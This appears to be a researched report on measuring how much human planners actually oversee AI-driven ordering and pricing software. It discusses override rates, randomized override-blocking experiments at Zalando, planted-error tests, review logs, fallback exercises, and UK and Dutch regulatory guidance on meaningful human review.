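In the spare-parts experiment, merchants' changes to forecasts raised profit. According to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, whether the changes helped depended on the product's margin, life-cycle stage and supplier size. A company that withdrew all override rights because of a poor average FVA could therefore lose profitable changes.

Planners may also stop intervening even though they still have the right to intervene. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO wanted people who review AI decisions to be confident that they wouldn't suffer for overriding those decisions. A planner whose appraisal includes her FVA doesn't have that confidence. She may make only the changes she is almost certain about, which would lower her override rate and raise her FVA. Her permissions in the ordering system would stay the same, but the software would decide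 more of the orders.

### When a trend is informative

A change in one company's override rate can be evidence about delegation only if the company can rule out other causes. Suppose the rate falls from 10% to 5%. Any of the following changes in the formula could explain the drop.

| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planners examine fewer orders | r = 50%, p = 20%, c = 0 | r = 25%, p = 20%, c = 0 |
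| Software makes fewer mistakes | r = 50%, p = 20%, c = 0 | r = 50%, p = 10%, c = 0 |
| Planners stop making habitual changes | r = 50%, p = 10%, c = 10% | r = 50%, p = 10%, c = 0 |

The first case is the only one in which planners have stopped checking orders they used to check. In the second, they check as many as before and find less to correct. In the third, they have stopped making changes they used to make without checking the orders.

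The trend in the override rate is most informative when the company keeps the same software and exception rule and counts the same class of orders in the same way. The software's accuracy should also stay about the same, since even an unchanged model can do better in a year when demand is steady. If the override rate falls under those conditions, planners are accepting more proposals of similar quality. They may be examining fewer proposals or examining them less critically, but either way they are relying more on the software. The company should also check the size of the changes, since the rate can fall just because planners have stopped making 1% adjustments.

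For a trend in override rates to reflect delegation, the planners, their incentives and the effort needed to make a change also have to stay roughly the same. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes to AI and the need to enter a corrected figure both affected how many suggestions people corrected. A new screen or a new head of planning could therefore produce a trend unrelated to how much authority the company has given the software.

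The trend in overrides is especially hard to interpret when a company replaces its software, because planners react both to the software's quality and to the AI label, as McKinley and colleagues found. Rebekah Brau, one of the researchers, notes that a company's planning process usually settles into reasonable performance over time and that introducing AI can disrupt it. A jump in overrides after a launch may reflect that disruption, and the later decline may only mean that planners have gotten used to the new system.

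Override counts also vary by chance. If planners change 4% of 1,000 lines in an average week and each change is independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 6. A fall from 40 overrides one week to 30 the next is unremarkable. In practice, overrides cluster around promotions and bulk edits, so the ordinary variation is probably larger.

Comparisons between companies usually fail because the factors that should be held constant all differ. Suppose one company has poor software, and its planners examine 30% of orders and change half of those, for an override rate of 15%. Another has excellent software, and its planners examine every order and change 3%. The second company's override rate is a fifth of the first's, even though its planners examine more than three times the share of orders. FVA is no better for this purpose, since planners with poor software have more mistakes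 to correct.

Comparing override rates is more likely to be informative within one company. If two of the wholesaler's depots sell similar products, use the same software and exception rule, and log changes the same way, a lasting difference in their override rates probably reflects how their planners work. It still wouldn't show which depot's planners examine more orders, because the planners who override less might be reading every proposal and agreeing with it.

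## Tests that would measure human control more directly

The wholesaler could find out which of its two depots has planners who check orders more carefully by slipping a few wrong quantities into the proposals at each depot and counting how many the planners correct. This is one of six tests that could measure what an override rate does not capture.

| Test | What it measures | Where people have tried it |
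|---|---|---|
| Block overrides at random | Influence on stock, sales and profit | Field experiments in supply chains and in pricing |
| Record the planner's own forecast before she sees the baseline | Influence on the forecast | Proposal |
| Plant known errors | Quality of review | Online experiment with emissions data, proposal for orders |
| Log which orders planners open, and for how long | Review share | Proposal |
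| Log changes to settings and exception rules | Influence that leaves no override | Proposal |
| Have staff plan without the system | Ability to take over | Laboratory experiment on pricing, proposal for orders |

Some companies may already run the tests marked as proposals without publishing the results. The system's permissions show who has the right to change an order, so no test is needed for that.

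### Blocking overrides at random

Each time a planner changes an order, the software randomly sends the supplier either her version or the original proposal, with equal odds. The company already knows how many drums she added or removed. By comparing the two groups of orders later, it also learns how her changes affected stock, missed sales and profit.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando that provide a detailed precedent. An algorithm sets a discount of 0% to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each know one part of the range, can override it, but only to lower the price, and they always choose the same discount for every country.

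The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the half of overrides that its forecasts ranked as worst. The researchers grouped similar products and blocked every override in a random half of the groups. The grouping was meant to make customers less likely to switch between a product with a blocked override and one without. The category managers didn't know about the experiment. The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality.

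| Effect of blocking, for products with an override | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all overrides | +15% | −39% | −38% | −12.7% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, worse half by prediction | +15% | −27% | −21% | +10.5% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, better half by prediction | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32.1% |

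(The paper gives price rises of 30% and 14% for the first two rows. Those are differences in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.)

The 237% looks large because profit on these products was small to begin with. In one half of the sample, products with overrides were losing money on average. The last row is more useful to Zalando because it suggests the company can predict which overrides to keep.

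In the second experiment, blocking every override had no clear effect on profit, with a 95% interval from about −29% to +4%. But unit sales of the affected products fell by 39% without their discounts, so the category managers had a great deal of influence that the profit result didn't show. A company that wants to measure control should look at how much blocking changes quantities, and assess profit separately.

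The same kind of test works in a supply chain. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* reports one at a car-parts retailer, which ignored merchants' overrides in randomly selected stores.

Smaller companies may struggle to collect enough data. Suppose the wholesaler's 40 weekly overrides raise profit by an average of £5 each, with a standard deviation of £60. To estimate the effect with a standard error of £2.50, the company would need to apply about 1,150 overrides and block another 1,150, which would take more than a year. Blocking that many would also cost about £5,800 in lost profit.

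The result can mislead if the software reacts to the blocking. In Zalando's second experiment, average prices across the whole range fell very slightly where the company blocked overrides. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm was balancing the overall price level. An order-up-to rule would also react, by proposing a larger order the week after a blocked increase. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of research on managers who can overrule a pricing algorithm, points out that overrides also change the sales data the algorithm learns from. If planners discover the experiment, they might ask for bigger changes or adjust the settings to get what they want.

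The company also has to exempt some overrides from random blocking, such as a planner's correction of an order for 870 drums that should have been for 87. The measured effect then applies only to the overrides the company was willing to block, which are probably the less important ones.

### Asking for the planner's forecast first

Before showing the baseline, the system asks the planner to type her own forecast. Suppose she enters 120 drums, then sees a baseline of 100 and settles on 105. The weight she gave her own view is

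(final forecast − baseline) ÷ (own forecast − baseline) = 5 / 20 = 25%.

Recording planners' own forecasts before they see the software's baseline can distinguish agreement from deference. Suppose two planners both leave a baseline of 100 unchanged, but one had forecast 100 beforehand and the other 130. The first agreed with the software, while the second abandoned her own forecast. She may have been right to do so, for example because she realised that the baseline already included the promotion she had in mind. But the software determined her final forecast in a way that it didn't determine her colleague's.

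If each forecast takes a planner ten minutes, 50 forecasts a week take more than eight hours and cost £125 at £15 an hour. The company should pick the 50 at random, because otherwise planners will volunteer the products they know best.

The weight is unreliable when the two forecasts are close. If the planner writes 101 against a baseline of 100 and then settles on 103, her weight is 300%. The company could leave out cases where the forecasts differ by less than 10%, but should count them separately as agreement. Planners may also remember last week's baseline, or type a careless figure because nobody will use it. A planner who has written down 120 may also defend it more stubbornly than she otherwise would. The company can check for this by comparing her override rate on forecasts with and without the extra step.

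### Planting known errors

In one test, a company puts wrong quantities in a few proposed orders and counts how many the planner corrects. A separate program keeps the true quantities and restores them before the orders reach a supplier.

Suppose the wholesaler plants 200 errors and the planner catches 30, so her catch rate, p, is 15%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of

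(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where n is 200 and z is 1.96. This comes to (0.1596 ± 0.0504) / 1.0192, or about 11% to 21%. Even at the top of that range, she misses nearly four errors in five. With only 20 planted errors and 3 caught, the rate would still be 15%, but the interval would run from 5% to 36%.

A low catch rate may not be the planner's fault. Suppose 160 of the 200 errors were in lines that the exception rule released without showing her, and she caught 30 of the other 40. She found 75% of the errors she was shown, so the company should improve the rule instead of telling her to read more carefully.

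If the planner could see all 200, her catch rate roughly indicates what share of the orders she examines, but the estimate depends on how hard the errors are to spot. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of misprints but only 31% of errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. If the planner does equally well on the orders she examines, a 15% catch rate means she examines about 18% of all the orders when the planted errors are like misprints, and about 48% when they are like the harder kind.

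The wholesaler has to spread the planted errors over many weeks. If it put all 200 into one week, a fifth of its 1,000 order lines would be wrong and the planner would soon notice. At eight a week, the test takes 25 weeks. Telling planners that tests take place, but not when, is fairer than testing them in secret, although they will probably check more carefully as a result. They may also start to distrust genuine proposals and make unnecessary overrides. The wholesaler has to keep the false quantities out of the data it uses to train later models. If the program that restores the true quantities fails, the wholesaler will receive a wrong order, such as 870 drums.

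The ICO suggests a similar way to check people who review AI decisions. *Human review*, part of its advice for technical and compliance staff, lists as an option "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information. The advice was not written for stock orders.

### Logging what planners open

The ordering system can record when a planner opens an order, what else she looks at and when she moves on. These records are the most direct measure of review share, and they are easy to collect if the software already stores them. But the company has to decide what counts as a review. Of the wholesaler's 1,000 lines, the planner might open 300, keep 180 of them open for at least ten seconds, and check the promotions calendar for 60. Her review share would be 30%, 18% or 6%, depending on the definition.

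A log of what planners view on screen is better at ruling out a review than at proving one. If an order never appeared on anyone's screen, nobody reviewed it, unless the planner works from an exported spreadsheet. But an order that stayed open for 40 minutes may only mean that the planner was away from her desk. Planners who know that the company counts clicks can also open every order without reading it.

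Approvals are even weaker evidence. At Zalando, pricing managers must approve category managers' discounts, but they do this in batches that can contain thousands of products, and they check only whether the overall level of discount fits the country's targets. A count of approved products would therefore include thousands that they never considered individually.

### Logging changes to settings

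For every change to a service level, a lead time or an exception rule, the company records the old and new values, who made the change and why. It then calculates the week's orders with the old value and again with the new one. For the manager's change to the drum's service level, the log would include the 24 extra drums and the effect on every other product the setting covers. Changes to exception rules may not alter any quantities, so for those the company should record how many orders no longer reach a planner.

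The number of changes managers make would be a weak measure of their control. Gouttes (2024) describes a newer version of Zalando's software in which pricing managers choose a single parameter, called alpha, to reach a country's financial target. Alpha has a theoretical meaning but can't be observed in practice, so managers need a tool that predicts the financial result of each value. One change to alpha could move prices across a whole country without the manager choosing any of them individually.

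Calculating orders twice is easy with an order-up-to rule, but if the company uses a machine-learning model that it retrains every week, it has to store old versions of the model and the data. The log can also overstate human control, since a manager may have accepted a value that the software vendor or an AI agent suggested. If nobody has changed a setting for five years, the log doesn't show whether someone reviews it every month or everyone has forgotten it.

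### Planning without the system

In this exercise, staff receive the sales history, stock figures and promotions calendar, but no forecasts or proposed orders. They work out the orders themselves while the real ones go out as usual. Once demand is known, the company compares what the two sets of orders would have cost.

The wholesaler's planner takes ten minutes a line, so she completes 48 lines in an eight-hour day. Suppose the company accepts an order if it would have cost at most 10% more than the software's, and 36 of the 48 pass. At that rate, she could place 180 acceptable orders in a five-day week, or 18% of the week's 1,000. The test day costs £120 in wages, and she may have to put off other work.

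*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants set prices themselves, others could adopt an algorithm whose suggestions they were free to override, and others could adopt one that made all their pricing decisions. A company could simulate the same three arrangements with past orders to see how much its planners depend on the software's proposals.

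Staff may do well in the exercise only because the week was easy. When products sell steadily, a planner can repeat last week's order, which won't work before Christmas or a month into an outage. The exercise also overstates what staff can do if it lets them use stock records that would disappear along with the planning software. The ICO suggests agreeing how long a fallback should stand in for a failed system, and a company could run the exercise for that long at least once.

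### What regulators ask companies to record

Data protection regulators have to judge whether a person really reviewed an automated decision, so they have had to decide what evidence to ask for. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects the reviewer to assess each decision before it takes effect, weigh the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. It also expects companies to record how the person was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed.

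The ICO's advice on human review also recommends logging overrides, the reasons for them, and what reviewers considered when making their final decisions. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, which predates recent changes to the law, asks companies to analyse why and how often reviewers accept the system's output, as well as why they reject it. It also argues that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer can only use the same data as the system. By that standard, a planner needs information the software lacks, such as what they learn from regular phone calls with customers.

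These criteria may still change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation on the draft closed in May 2026, and a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published in November 2026, still described the guidance as forthcoming.

The Dutch data protection regulator published its own guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* notes that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that the same regulator fined Uber €825m in August 2026 for suspending drivers automatically. Uber has appealed.

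The ICO's rules apply only when a system makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on the person it is about, and no human is meaningfully involved, so they don't cover orders for detergent. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an earlier draft of the Dutch guidance, has a similar scope. But the rules could cover decisions related to stock planning. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* lists withdrawing shifts and scoring performance as possible examples. If the wholesaler's software cut warehouse shifts whenever orders fell, or set a planner's pay from her forecast value added, the company might need to show that a person had reviewed each decision.

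The wholesaler could voluntarily apply the legal standard to its orders, but it would have to count the 900 lines that its exception rule releases each week as solely automated. A purchasing manager might be happy with that. The law requires a review of every decision because each one could harm somebody, whereas a company can accept a few bad detergent orders if checking every order would cost more.

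### Two companies with the same override rate

Suppose a paint wholesaler and a stationery wholesaler each place 1,000 order lines a week, and planners at each company change 50 of them. Both companies then run the other tests and fill in a scorecard.

| | Paint | Stationery |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, all lines | 5% | 5% |
| Review share | 80% | 6% |
| Planted errors caught | 124 of 200 (62%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
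| Lines altered by changes to settings | 2% | 30% |
| Lines staff could place acceptably without the system | 45% | 10% |

The 95% intervals for the catch rates are 55% to 68% for paint and 3% to 9% for stationery, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. If the errors were evenly spread, paint planners caught 124 of about 160 errors in the lines they reviewed, and stationery planners caught 10 of about 12. Both groups found most of the errors in the lines they reviewed, but stationery planners reviewed far fewer orders, so their lower catch rate does not necessarily mean they are less skilled.

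If a software fault corrupted ten random lines a week, the paint planners would miss about four and the stationery planners nine or ten. If the software failed for a week, paint staff could place 450 acceptable orders and stationery staff could place 100.

Managers at the stationery company have considerable influence, because they changed 30% of the week's lines through settings. They can make the company hold more stock of everything, but they are unlikely to notice a single bad order. The stationery company has delegated individual orders much further than the paint company has, and the 5% that both report does not reflect this difference.

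### Measuring a whole industry

An outside observer could fill in little of this scorecard for a whole industry. Some override rates are public because companies let researchers publish them. Zalando's overrides, for example, covered about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Vendors and their customers also advertise untouched shares. But review logs, catch rates and exercise results are internal records, and the data protection rules don't require companies to create them for stock orders, let alone publish them.

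A questionnaire would be the easiest way to gather more evidence. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking platform, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely. But planning managers could answer wrongly, just as most employers the ICO dealt with misjudged how much their tools were deciding.

Companies would therefore have to measure the same things in the same way. They would need to agree on a class of decisions, such as weekly orders for established products, and on which software output counts as the baseline when an AI agent revises it. They would also need to agree on the smallest change that counts as an override, what a planner must do for an order to count as reviewed, and how good a planner's unaided order has to be. They would need to plant the same set of errors, because a company that planted only misprints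 could report a much higher catch rate than one that planted subtle mistakes.

The observer then has to combine the results. Suppose a grocery chain places a million order lines a week and changes 1% of them, while nine small wholesalers place 1,000 each and change 40%. The override rate is 1.3% across all lines but 36% for the average company. A report on the industry should give both figures, because the first describes the typical order and the second describes the typical company.

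Companies also have reasons to slant their answers in either direction. One that is seeking investors may want to look highly automated, while one that has just thrown away a large amount of stock may want to stress that people check everything. Planners who fear for their jobs benefit from high review shares, and their departments often keep the records.

An industry body could make misreporting harder by running the same program on every company's raw logs, supplying the planted errors itself and choosing the date of the unaided exercise. Companies would still have to agree to take part, and those that suspect their staff can't plan without the software have the least reason to do so. A voluntary survey would therefore probably overstate how well the industry could cope without it.
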